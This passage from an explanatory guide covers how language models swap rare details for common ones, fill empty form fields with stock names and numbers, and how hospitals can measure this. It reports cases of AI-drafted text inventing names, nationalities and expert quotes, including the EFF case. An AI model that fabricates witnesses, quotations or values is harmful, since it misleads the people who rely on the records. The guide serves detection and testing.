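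It also generated more reasoning tokens for unlikely answers than for likely ones. On acronyms and the cipher, it used far more tokens for the rare version of the task than for the common one, though its accuracy was nearly identical on both. The researchers suggest that the model may favor likely text both when it writes its reasoning and when it chooses between lines of reasoning.

OpenAI released o1 in 2024, and current models are much stronger, so o1's scores don't indicate how often current models fail. But its results still show that a model can improve greatly overall and keep its preference for likely text. If a supplier claims that a new model makes half as many errors, a buyer can't tell from that figure whether the remaining errors involve rare details.

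### Original names that return in summaries

News summaries are a more realistic test because the model has to read an article and rewrite it. To study gender bias, Steen and Markert (2024), in *Bias in News Summarization*, made 20 versions of each of 683 news articles, replacing people's first names, pronouns and titles but keeping their surnames. For instance, an article about Mikhail Gorbachev might become one about Mary Gorbachev.

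Some summaries restored the original name. Gorbachev, Richard Nixon and the East German leader Erich Honecker were among the names that Llama-2 models most often included in summaries when the altered articles did not mention them. Models also added first names where an article gave only a surname. This adds a detail from memory instead of swapping one name for another. Steen and Markert checked Llama-2's unsupported names by hand and concluded that most were either restored originals or added first names.

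Their counts give a rough estimate of how often this happened. Across 13,660 summaries, the largest Llama-2 model produced 285 unsupported names that the researchers could identify as male or female, about one in every 48 summaries. The middle-sized model produced 580, or one in every 24. These figures include the added first names, so the rate of restored names was lower. The results come from a 2023 model family and involve famous surnames, which are strong cues. A witness whom nobody has written about would probably be misnamed less often.

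These restorations also show why "common" should apply to the whole name. The model changed "Mary Gorbachev" to "Mikhail Gorbachev", which is a much more common name, even though "Mary" is a far more frequent first name in English than "Mikhail". Someone counting only single words would conclude that the model had replaced a common word with a rare one.

A name can also lead a model to add facts that the article doesn't contain. When Steen and Markert changed an economist's first name to Melissa, the summarising model BART described her as the company's first female executive. They also cite a 2023 study by Ladhak and colleagues, who found that models tend to invent people's nationalities in biographical summaries. A likely cause is the well-known tendency of language models to associate names with nationalities. In a report on a workplace accident, an assumed nationality could wrongly suggest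 that a worker had misunderstood a warning.

### Summaries that are too broad

A summary can also lose a rare detail without putting a common one in its place. Peters and Chin-Yee studied this in scientific writing. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), they compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did any of the following:

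- described a whole category without saying how many members it covered, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- put a finding in the present tense, as though it applied beyond the people in the study
- recommended an action

For medical articles, they also had expert summaries from the journal service NEJM Journal Watch. The odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). An odds ratio can be much larger than the ratio of the underlying percentages. If 40% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, for example, the models' figure would be about 76%, which is less than twice as high.

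Of the original medical abstracts, 20% contained a broad conclusion. In summaries written with a simple prompt, the share was 89% for LLaMA 3.3 70B, 65% for ChatGPT-4o and 31% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking for accuracy often raised the share, from 65% to 80% for ChatGPT-4o and from 46% to 87% for DeepSeek, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31% to 24%. A general request to be accurate may not help, so a drafting system's instructions should name the details to keep.

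Lowering the *temperature*, which controls how random the sampling is, from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. This does not cure frequency swaps, because at temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely next token and can repeat the same swap in every draft.

A broad summary of the nurse's note might read "batteries in this pump model swell", although the note describes only one battery. Or it might read "the pump had a battery fault", which is true but leaves out the danger. Neither is a frequency swap, but the second could lead to one if another system summarises it. "A battery fault" contains no evidence against the usual explanation, so the next summary could easily state that the battery had run down.

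Summaries can also change the tone of a text. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, used a model to label interviews and product reviews, along with their summaries, as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from the source's in about 22% of cases. All four summarising models were small or old. For the interviews, the label went from negative to neutral in 8.9% to 13.1% of summaries and from neutral to negative in 7.3% to 8.6%. We can't tell from this whether the models tend to play down bad news without knowing how many interviews started out negative and how many neutral. For the same reason, testing whether models replace rare details with common ones requires counting errors in both directions.

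### How often current models change a clear detail

The most relevant result for recent models comes from Hu and colleagues, who asked models questions about pairs of scientists. Most model settings made no errors once the prompt included both profiles. This suggests that strong models seldom ignore short, clear text. But the models only had to choose between two names, which is easier than keeping every detail correct across a full report.

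The less reassuring results come from different tasks. ClashEval used older models and questions that those models could not answer from memory. Wen and colleagues tested current models, but on long, repetitive strings. In FaithC4, models restored altered words on cleanly printed pages, but they had to read the pages as images. None of these studies measures how often a leading model replaces a rare detail with a common one while drafting a report from clean text. The rate is probably low for a detail stated clearly in a short file, but these results don't establish a figure.

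A low swap rate could still produce regular errors. Suppose a model swaps one rare detail in every 1,000, and a hospital group uses it for 50 reports a day with 20 rare details in each. On average, one report a day would contain a swap, but a trial of ten reports would probably contain none.

### Comparing the draft with its source

Because the source contains the right answer, software can do much of the checking. The obvious method is to search the source for every name and number in the draft. If "omeprazole" is in the report but not in the nurse's note, the software flags it.

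This check fails when the common substitute appears somewhere else in the file. Many patients take omeprazole, so it could easily be in this patient's list of regular medicines. The search would find it there and pass the wrong drug. The software should therefore also list the names, numbers and unusual words in the note and report any that the draft leaves out. That list would include "fomepizole", and it should also include "swollen", which a search limited to names and numbers would miss.

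The second check will produce more false alarms, because a summary is supposed to leave things out. Limiting it to details that would change what someone does keeps the list manageable. Both checks can also pass a draft that puts correct details in the wrong places. If the report says that the pump was giving omeprazole and that the patient regularly takes fomepizole, every word appears in the file. Someone has to compare the sentence with the note to notice that the two drugs are swapped.

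## Spotting default names and numbers that fill a gap

An incident form may ask for something the nurse never mentioned. Suppose the recording gives no time for the failure and names no witness, but the form has a box for each, and the system writes:

> Time of failure: 02:15. Witness: Sarah Chen, staff nurse.

The system filled each gap with a *stock value*, a name or number that a model tends to produce when its input doesn't determine the answer. It had no rare detail to misread or forget. The pump's log shows 02:17, so the time the system gave is a frequency swap. The witness is also a frequency swap if a colleague with a rarer name saw the pump fail, but a free invention if nobody did. We can't tell from the recording whether anyone saw it.

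### Two kinds of familiar name

Unlike Sarah, which is familiar because many people have the name, Elara is familiar mainly to people who read stories written by language models. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, by asking for a story with no further instructions. About half the stories had a lighthouse. The name Elias appeared in 26.5% of all the stories, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. Elias occurred 2,428 times per million words (Zipf frequency 6.4), compared with 2.7 times per million (Zipf frequency 3.4) in a collection of 2,700 recent English novels.

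*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, November 2026) compared such names with official registers. The researchers collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models, counting versions of the same model with reasoning or image input separately. Most prompts supplied five pictograms that the story had to include in order.

| Language | Most frequent name in the models' stories | Most popular name in the register |
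|---|---|---|
| English | Elara, 18.0% of named characters | Jacob, 0.7% |
| Spanish | Leo, 9.2% | Maria, 12.3% |
| French | Leo, 16.6% | Leo, 0.7% |
| German | Elias, 10.0% | Sophie, 1.0% |

The Spanish register gives cumulative totals and the others give births in a single year, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Still, Elara came first or second in every language but was not among the 100 most popular names in any of the registers. Elias was in the German top 100, and 0.7% of Berlin's newborns were given the name in 2023, so it isn't unusual in a German record.

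The name Elara is common only in text written by language models, so its frequency in ordinary text can't explain why models produce it. If a system changed a witness's name from Emma to Elara, it would be replacing a common name with a rare one by that measure. Software that flags names by their frequency in ordinary text would therefore not recognise Elara as a default name.

### Counting repeated names

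Mozo Quesada and colleagues measure repetition with the *Slop Ratio*, the probability that two characters picked at random have the same name. If there are N characters and cᵢ of them have name i, then:

Slop Ratio = Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

A hospital could apply the same measure to witness names that its system added without a source. Suppose ten reports contain ten such names: Sarah Chen four times, James Wilson three times and three others once each. The ratio is (4 × 3 + 3 × 2) / (10 × 9) = 18/90 = 0.20, so two of these names picked at random would match one time in five. The count should leave out names in the source, because the same real nurse may witness several incidents.

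Calculating the ratio doesn't require a list of suspicious names, so it can reveal a favourite name that nobody has noticed. The ratio averaged 0.073 across 19 of the models, excluding Llama 3.3 70B, which seldom named its characters.

Given a list of its 20 most frequent names and told not to use them, each model repeated new ones instead. The most common name changed from Tiber to Hemlock for Gemma 3 27B, from Elias to Veyra for Ministral 3 14B, and from Elara to Zog for Qwen 3.6. Llama 3.3 70B became more repetitive, naming 78 characters Zorvath in about 200 stories.

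In the figures from Mozo Quesada and colleagues, a ban reduced repetition, though some of it moved to other names. The average ratio for the 19 models fell from 0.073 to 0.016, and the rise in new favourites cancelled less than a fifth of the fall in old ones. The paper concludes more strongly that a ban moves the repetition without removing it. The ban also made the names less realistic. The share of characters whose first name appears in a register fell from 52.2% to 20.2% in English and from 42.7% to 8.7% in German.

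A general instruction to avoid clichéd names did not help at all, and letting the model reason before writing did not help either. Reasoning earlier helped models recall rare facts, but when a character has no true name, the model has nothing to recall.

The researchers' own remedy, *speculative naming*, works in four steps:

1. The model writes the story with placeholders where the names should go.
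2. It proposes five sets of names and gives each set a probability.
3. A program looks up how often each name has appeared in the model's earlier stories and in the current batch.
4. The program chooses a set. The strictest version takes the most probable set in which every name has a share below 2%.

This reduced the average ratio to 0.004 but used 3.3 times as many tokens as usual. Most of the improvement came from the first two steps, which reduced the ratio to 0.008 without any counting.

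Speculative naming suits fiction, but it would make false records harder to detect, because a reviewer may notice a false name that repeats. Varying the false names doesn't make them more accurate. A system that drafts records should use only the placeholder from this method and leave it for a person to fill in.

### Favourite numbers

Models also overuse certain numbers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It returned 42 in 78% of 200 attempts. When told not to pick 42, it returned 37 in 52% of attempts. Five other models favoured 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1.

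When a model recalls facts from memory, conflicting answers to the same question are a warning sign. Comparing answers is less useful for detecting default values, because the model often repeats them. If a model gives 42 in 78% of attempts, two independent attempts will both give 42 about 61% of the time. When a system fills an empty field with the same value in two drafts, the match may show only that the model defaults to that value.

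Newer models behave similarly. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude-4.6 repeatedly gave the same "random" four-digit PIN, although 10,000 were possible. Kimi-K2.5 spread its choices almost evenly between −10 and 10 when asked in English, but always gave the same number when asked in Chinese.

Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probability of every possible answer for 18 lines of open models. The most common favourite in the range 1 to 100 was 42, but most of the models tuned to follow instructions favoured a different number. The tuned models almost never chose either end of a range, and they avoided multiples of 10, which got at most 12% of the probability they would have if every number were equally likely.

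A blank time field on a form might instead lead a model to write a round time, because people often write round times there. None of these studies tested what a model puts in an empty field, so 02:15 is still a guess. The results do show that looking only for round figures is not enough, because an invented badge or serial number has to look arbitrary and may be one of a few numbers that the model produces often.

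The same problem may affect ratings. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) measures which scores a model gives most often when it has nothing to judge, and treats that tendency as a bias in the model's scores when it acts as an evaluator. If an incident form requires a severity from 0 to 10 and the file gives no basis for one, the system's answer may reflect a similar tendency.

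A model's favourite answer can also depend on a single unit in its network. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked Qwen3-4B for numbers between 1 and 40 and found that switching off one unit raised the share of 17s from 2% to 77%. A list of one model's favourites may therefore be of little use after the model is updated.

### Why models develop favourites

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on examples of good answers, and then on people's judgements of which answers are better. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that these judgements contain a *typicality bias*, meaning that people prefer familiar text even when it is no better.

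To test this, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset in which raters had scored correctness and helpfulness separately. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. An answer counted as more typical if a model with only pretraining gave it a higher probability, and raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful.

*Verbalized Sampling* then works out what training on such ratings would do. The reward for an answer is:

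reward = true quality + α × log(base probability) + noise

The base probability is the one the pretrained model gives the answer, and α is the strength of the typicality bias. Preference training usually includes a penalty, β, for moving far from the pretrained model. Among equally good answers, the best trade-off is:

new probability ∝ (base probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

With illustrative values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, γ is 6. If one name was twice as likely as another before training, it becomes 2⁶ = 64 times as likely afterwards. This would matter in a witness field, for example, because almost any name suits the form equally well.

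The formula raises every probability to the same power, so it can make the most likely name even more likely but can't change which name that is. Elara is rare in novels and on the web. So either the pretrained model already gave it a high probability in this kind of story, or later training did.

Some evidence suggests that the default names come from later training. Hamilton and Mimno searched the training data of OLMo 3, an open model, and found that "Elara" occurred 1.2 times per million words in web fiction but 108 times per million in the stories used after pretraining. They also searched for 11 stock words, including the three names and "lighthouse". At least one appeared in 3.0% of the stories the model learned to imitate, 8.0% of those in its preference data and 10.9% of those used in the last stage, reinforcement learning.

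But only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories (3.9%) contained any of these words, compared with 88.3% of the stories that the four models wrote. Mozo Quesada and colleagues say this work traced the pattern to those 3,053 stories, but Hamilton and Mimno say the amount of such material can't explain the pattern. They speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which leaves harmless stories about lighthouse keepers.

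Variety also falls before preference training begins. Jang and colleagues asked successive versions of OLMo-2 to make random choices with stated odds, and measured how much of the probability went to the wrong options. This share was 0.236 after pretraining, 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. About 40% of the increase came before preference training, so typicality bias in ratings can't be the only cause.

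*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) suggests that models favour 42 because it is common in their training text. Frequency is a plausible explanation for 42 but not for the name Elara. Huang and Liu say it is still an open question how number preferences arise in training.

### Asking for several answers

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Verbalized Sampling, is to ask the model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, and a probability for each. This made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one answer at a time did. The probabilities may not be essential, because *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that simply asking for all the answers in one list worked about as well.

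Some default names remain common even with this method. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues used it without counting earlier names, Elara remained the most frequent name throughout one model's run of 209 stories.

A reviewer could adapt the method by asking the system for five possible witnesses and the passage that supports each. If the system gives five plausible names but no supporting passages, that would suggest the file doesn't identify anyone. The reviewer should ignore any probabilities the system gives, because they may reflect only how well a name suits a nurse in a story.

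### When decoding averages the candidates

Changing the decoding settings does little to reduce stock values in ordinary chat models. Ansari found that excluding the least likely tokens, a common setting, made number choices only slightly less even, so most of the unevenness was already in the models' probabilities. Jang and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would need a temperature of about 17 to turn one of its strongest preferences into a 70/30 split, but the highest available setting was 2.

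Decoding matters much more in the models that Yang and Pan studied in *GRAFT* (October 2026), which are continuous diffusion models rather than the usual chatbots. They represent each word as a point in a space with many dimensions. To generate a passage, they start from random points and move them all towards words over many steps. At each step, each point moves towards the average of the words that could fill its position, weighted by their probabilities.

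Averaging favours common words. Suppose a rare word sits at 0 on a single dimension and a common word at 10, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. Their average is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is closer to the common word. The next step starts from 7, so the model gives the common word an even higher probability. Sampling would choose the rare word in about 30% of drafts, but repeated averaging would almost always replace it with the common one.

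ELF, the main model in the study, used common words at nearly the human rate but used the rarest words, those below Zipf 2, at only 0.30 times the human rate. Making the model six times larger did not help. In the noise test described in the first section, the strongest competing word replaced 31.8% of the rare words that ELF lost. A word picked at random from the vocabulary would do so about 0.003% of the time. GPT-2 avoids the averaging because it picks one word at a time. Its rare-word use ranged from 0 to 1.27 times the human rate, depending on its decoding rule.

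When Yang and Pan gave the last step, which turns points into words, the points for undamaged human text, it recovered the correct word at all 124,212 positions. This suggests that the shortage of rare words arises earlier, so their method, GRAFT, stops the process partway. It finds rare words that still have a reasonable probability but are less probable than another word, then starts again with those rare words fixed in place. GRAFT raised the four tested models' use of rare words from between 0.42 and 0.77 times the human rate to between 0.82 and 1.10 times. The restored words are plausible according to the model's probabilities, but they may still be factually wrong.

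The effect was strongest when the model had no source to copy from. Translation, where the original contains the rare words, was largely unaffected. In the model's summaries, 3.53% of the names appeared in neither the article nor a dictionary, compared with 0.82% in summaries written by people.

### The invented EFF staff

In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, reported that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five supposed EFF experts in two months: Sarah Chen, Javier Morales, Caitlin Chin, Emma Rodriguez and Mikko Kopponen. EFF employs none of them. After EFF contacted the site, the site published another article quoting Jared Cohen as EFF's executive director. EFF has never had an executive director by that name.

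EFF suspected AI but did not establish that a model wrote the articles. Six names are also not enough to show that a model produces these names especially often. Sarah Chen and Emma Rodriguez combine common first names and surnames, but Mikko Kopponen is an unusual name in English.

Techdirt, a technology news site, republished EFF's post with links to the articles. One was about police cameras, a natural subject for an EFF expert, but another was about a fan's 3D model of a favourite character. News articles often quote an outside expert, and whoever or whatever wrote these seems to have supplied one whether or not the subject called for it. A model filling in a form with a box for a witness could make the same mistake.

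Looking up the names would have exposed these experts, but it would not catch every false quotation. In September 2025, EFF described an article on another site that quoted Eva Galperin, a real EFF staff member. Galperin said she had never spoken to the site. When a draft attributes a statement to a real person and the file contains no record of it, the reviewer has to ask that person whether they said it.

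### Signs to look for

The strongest sign is a name or number that the source does not contain. Others can help a reviewer decide where to look first:

- **Every field is full.** People reporting an incident at the end of a shift usually leave something out, so a complete form drafted from a short recording deserves a closer look.
- **Unrelated records share a detail.** The same witness, badge number or time may appear on wards that have nothing to do with each other. One reviewer may never see both records, so someone needs to compare them across the organisation.
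- **A person appears only once.** A witness or expert may have a name and a job title but no contact details, and no part in the rest of the file.
- **A measurement has no origin.** An exact time needs a clock, a log or a person who noted it.
- **A name suits the story better than the place.** Elara is an unlikely name for a hospital porter in most towns, although a porter could have it.

Learning the defaults of the system in use also helps. Someone can give it several unrelated test files that lack a time or a witness and note what it writes. The files should be in the same language as the real records, because the models' 50 most frequent names overlapped very little between languages.

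A detail that looks like a default may still be correct. The ward may well employ a nurse called Sarah Chen, so the reviewer should check the rota and ask her before removing her name.

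## Measuring how often a system makes the swap

None of the studies so far gives a swap rate for a current system that drafts reports, so an organisation has to measure its own. It can do this by giving the system two versions of the same document, one with a rare detail and one with a common detail in its place, and counting how often the system reproduces each detail correctly. The common version is needed for comparison because a system that gets 6% of rare drug names wrong may get common ones wrong just as often, in which case rarity isn't the cause.

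### Choosing the details

The test should cover details that would change what someone does. On the nurse's ward, these include drug names, doses, times, device names, people's names and types of failure. Past incident reports are a good source of examples.

A test should report a separate result for each kind of detail, because an average can hide a weakness in one of them. *Large Language Models Are Robust to Low-Frequency Words in Grammatical Evaluation*, an earlier version of White and Arase's work on rare words, breaks its results down by type of grammar. Moving from common to very rare words lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on one type and raised it by 2.8 points on another.

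### Estimating how common an item is

Word-frequency lists are the quickest source. Speer, in *wordfreq*, provides free software that looks up Zipf frequencies in over 40 languages, using text from Wikipedia, subtitles, news, books and social media. It has several limits:

- The data stops at about 2021, so a newer drug may look rarer than it is.
- Words missing from the list score 0, which means only that the software didn't find them.
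- Apart from years, it estimates the frequency of longer numbers from their first digit and their pattern of digits. It therefore gives 15 and 17 the same frequency and can't show whether 02:15 is more common than 02:17.
- It assumes that words in a phrase often appear together. "Owl-flavored" scores 3.3, or about twice per million words, which is far too high. An unusual combination of first name and surname would have the same problem.

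Wikipedia page views are useful for well-known people, places and companies, but not for subjects without an article, such as most nurses or a swollen battery. Views also measure readers' interest, not how often a name appears in text, and bots can distort them. Bots disguised as people inflated the counts in May and June 2025, according to heise online's news report *Wikipedia*. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained small models on Wikipedia and found that the number of training passages mentioning both the subject and the answer was a better predictor than page views of whether a model would answer a question correctly.

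Searchable collections of web text can provide counts of this kind. *Infini-gram* (2024) covers 5 trillion tokens of open training data and can find documents that contain several phrases together, such as "infusion pump" and "fomepizole". *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers 46 terabytes of internet text and has a public search page. Unlike a word list, these tools can be used to compare how often "battery had swollen" and "battery had drained" appear, or how often two exact times do.

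Text-search tools match strings of characters rather than meanings, so a search for "Buffalo" finds the city, the animal and the football team. When Gottesman and colleagues searched for exact names, the share of results about the right entity fell to 84% as they retrieved more passages. It fell to 27% when they added other names for each entity and ignored capital letters. With their own index, which links each mention to a particular entity, the share stayed above 97%, but the index covers only Wikipedia. Even an exact count from an open collection is only an estimate of what the leading models saw in training.

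Someone testing a hospital's system should also use local records, such as the pharmacy's dispensing data, because a drug can be rare in general but common on one ward. The simplest approach is to call a drug rare only if it is rare in both the general source and the local records. If a person or device has several names, the tester should count the name used in the document separately from the total for all the names, because Nishida and colleagues found that both counts are related to accuracy.

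### Building the pairs

One pair might contain these sentences in otherwise identical notes:

> At 02:17 the infusion pump giving fomepizole stopped.

> At 02:17 the infusion pump giving omeprazole stopped.

The two items should match in every way that could affect the result, apart from frequency:

- *Length.* Both drug names have ten letters.
- *Spelling difficulty.* If the rare name closely resembles another drug's name, the common one should too. The tests on printed pages showed that models rewrite words that look like common ones and leave random strings alone.
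- *Number of tokens.* White and Arase found that rarer words split into more tokens, and each token is another chance to make a mistake. Several developers publish tools that count tokens.
- *Position.* The item should be in the same sentence and the same part of the file.

Perfect matches are hard to find, so the tester should record any remaining differences. The rest of the note should ideally fit both drugs, because a mention of antifreeze poisoning would make fomepizole easier to keep and omeprazole harder.

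The two items should also be far apart in frequency. For their later benchmark, White and Arase chose common words between 3.5 and 5.5 on the Zipf scale, rare words between 2.4 and 3.2, and very rare words between 1.2 and 2.2, leaving gaps between the bands. They checked the frequency of each word's exact form, since "walked" and "walks" can differ. They left proper names unchanged, so their reassuring results don't apply to names.

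The tester should insert the common item and the rare item into the same template, because editing a real report to make only the rare version can itself cause errors. In White and Arase's earlier experiment, Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.7% on the original sentences, 72.5% when the researchers substituted different common words, and 70.8% when they substituted very rare ones. Someone who compared only the first and last scores would attribute the whole 8.9-point drop to rarity, but substituting common words also lowered the score by 7.2 points.

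If the system starts from speech, a person should read the notes aloud, because speech synthesisers make their own mistakes on rare words. *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* reports that, by its strictest count, two synthesisers made errors on 3.4% and 4.7% of very rare words and on almost no common words. About half of these errors may be spelling variants, but the rest would make a drafting system look worse on rare details than it is.

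### Running the system and sorting the results

Each document should go through the whole system, from the recording or scan to the finished report, with the settings used in daily work. The tester should start a new session each time, so that the system can't copy a detail from the other version. Saving the output of every stage lets the tester find where an error began. If the transcript is right and the draft is wrong, the tester can ask the model about the detail alone, as TrapQA did with its scientists, to check whether the model had read it correctly.

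Running the system five times on each document is a reasonable start. The tester should decide in advance which run counts for the main result, usually the first, and use the others to see how consistently the errors recur. In daily use, comparing drafts from several runs might reveal a missing detail if it disappeared in only one of the five test runs, but won't if it disappeared in all of them.

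The tester then classifies each result as kept, swapped for a more common item, otherwise altered, dropped, or made vague. "Otherwise altered" includes misspellings and swaps for a rarer item. A program can find most of the kept details by searching for the original word, but a person should read the sentences where it is missing or in the wrong place.

The *swap rate* is:

swap rate = rare details replaced by a common substitute / all rare details tested

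Dropped and vague details stay in the denominator of the swap rate. Otherwise, a system that began dropping rare details could appear to swap more often, even if the number of swaps stayed the same.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital tests a system on 400 pairs. The system fails to keep the rare item in 24 pairs and the common item in 4. Both counts include 2 pairs in which it keeps neither.

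| | Common item kept | Common item altered |
|---|---|---|
| Rare item kept | 374 | 2 |
| Rare item altered | 22 | 2 |

An item counts as altered unless the system kept it. The system altered 6% of rare items and 1% of common ones, a difference of 5 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 3 to 7).

*McNemar's test* checks whether chance could explain the difference. It uses only the 24 *discordant* pairs, in which the system kept one item and altered the other. If rarity made no difference, the rare item would be the altered one in about half of these pairs, as with 24 tosses of a fair coin. The actual split is 22 to 2. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is:

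p = 2 × (1 + 24 + 276) / 2²⁴ ≈ 0.00004

The numbers in brackets are the number of ways to get 0, 1 and 2 heads in 24 tosses. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the result, and if the items are well matched, the system handles rare details worse than common ones.

The test doesn't show that the system replaces rare details with common ones, because p would be the same if all 24 were misspellings. To find out, the hospital has to look up how common each replacement is. Suppose the full results are:

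| Outcome | Rare items | Common items |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 376 | 396 |
| Swapped for a commoner item | 14 | 0 |
| Swapped for a rarer item | 3 | 1 |
| Misspelled | 2 | 1 |
| Dropped | 3 | 1 |
| Made vague | 2 | 1 |

The swap rate is 14/400, or 3.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 6%.

The *direction test* compares the number of rare items that became more common ones (14) with the number of common items that became rarer ones (1). If the swaps happened only because the names resemble each other, the two numbers should be about equal. If no pair had both kinds of swap, the same coin-toss calculation gives a p-value of about 0.001.

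The replacements may be common simply because most drugs are more common than fomepizole, so a system that picked the wrong drug at random would usually pick a more common one. To check, the hospital can list the drugs with names similar to each original and calculate what share are more common than the original. The system replaced 17 rare items with other real items, 14 of which were more common. If 80% of the similar names are more common, random choice would produce about 13.6 more common replacements out of 17. In that case, the system has trouble with rare names but shows no clear preference for common ones. The swap rate is 3.5% and the records are equally wrong whether or not the system prefers common names.

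### How many pairs to test

McNemar's test needs at least six discordant pairs to give p below 0.05, and if there are only six, all must go the same way (2/2⁶ ≈ 0.03). The example uses 400 pairs because 100 would produce only about six discordant ones at the example's rate, and a single one in the other direction would make the result inconclusive. A hospital that wants separate answers for drugs, times and names needs several hundred pairs of each.

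A test that finds no swaps doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives r ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. With no swaps in 300 trials, the rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the hospital group described earlier, whose reports contain 1,000 rare details a day, would have about ten swaps a day. Showing that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a swap.

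*Measuring the Verifier's Floor* reports a similar limit. One synthesiser made no errors on 7,889 common words, and the researchers put the upper limit on its error rate at 0.05%. This is slightly higher than the 0.04% given by the rule of three because they used a two-sided interval, which has an upper limit of about 3.7/n when there are no errors.

These formulas assume that trials are independent, and repeated runs of the same document are not. If a hospital tests 30 details ten times each and finds no swaps, it has 300 results but only 30 details, so the upper limit on the swap rate for new details is closer to 10% than to 1%. Several details in one document can also fail together. To account for this, *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* resampled whole sentences instead of single words for most of its confidence intervals. A hospital can similarly resample whole documents.

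### Scores that hide the errors

Suppliers often report a single average score. Rare details make up so little of a text that errors in them barely change the score, as happened with the word error rates for transcripts.

ROUGE, a common score for summaries, has the same weakness. It measures how many words or phrases a draft shares with a reference text written by a person. If a 200-word draft matches its reference except for one drug name, the simplest version of ROUGE gives it 0.995 out of 1. In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) planted eleven kinds of error in clinical notes, one at a time. ROUGE and two other scores that compare a note with a reference fell by at most 0.037. In *Beyond Fluency*, Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026) note that standard scores for reports on spine scans often fail to penalise a finding placed at the wrong vertebra.

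The reference can also be wrong. Clinicians who checked 40 reference notes for Gupta and colleagues found unsupported statements in 32 and missing facts in all 40. One note described a left wrist examination for a patient who had come in with right arm pain. A paired test avoids this problem because the tester knows which word belongs in the sentence.

*Perplexity* measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and developers usually treat a lower value as better. Because models give rare words low probabilities, replacing them with common ones can lower perplexity. When Yang and Pan increased the number of steps their smallest ELF model took, its perplexity fell from 44.5 to 19.0, but repetition of four-word phrases rose twelvefold. A general measure of word variety also looked normal, although the model used far too few rare words.

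### When another model checks the drafts

Reading thousands of drafts takes a long time, so many developers use a second language model to judge them. The judge needs the source. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested three judges on a set of claims. They scored each judge by averaging the share of bad claims it flagged and the share of good claims it left alone, so guessing would score 0.5. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. In another test, the most relevant 11% of the source was nearly as useful for finding errors as the whole, so a judge can work from the few sentences around the detail.

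Narrow questions also help. When Gupta and colleagues asked judges one broad question about text in the wrong section of a note, the judges found every planted error but also flagged 70% of the unaltered notes. The researchers calculated a score by adding the share of errors found to the share of unaltered notes left alone, then subtracting 1. Separate questions about particular pairs of sections raised this score from 0.30 to 0.72, although the gain was only 0.19 to 0.26 when the researchers put equal effort into both kinds of prompt. For a swap test, "Which drug does this draft say the pump was giving?" is better than "Is this draft accurate?" A program can then compare the answer with the original word.

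More seriously, the judge may favour the common substitute too. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) cites earlier work on *familiar knowledge bias*, a preference among judges for answers that describe commonly encountered knowledge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same one. This inflated the measured accuracy of models that were less accurate than the judge, especially those from the judge's own developer.

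Adding more judges may not solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different developers shared errors about as much as judges from the same developer. Looking for contradictions between answers has a similar limit, because models that consistently make the same mistake don't contradict each other (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, 2026).

Judges can still be fairly accurate. When Pan and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Sol to grade answers about little-known facts, its grades matched those of human annotators 90% to 93% of the time. But the disagreement rate of 7% to 10% is larger than the swap rate in the worked example, so measuring that rate with such a judge would require a correction.

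*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes one. People label a sample of drafts, which gives the judge's *sensitivity* (the share of real errors it flags) and *specificity* (the share of correct drafts it passes). For swaps, the correction is:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

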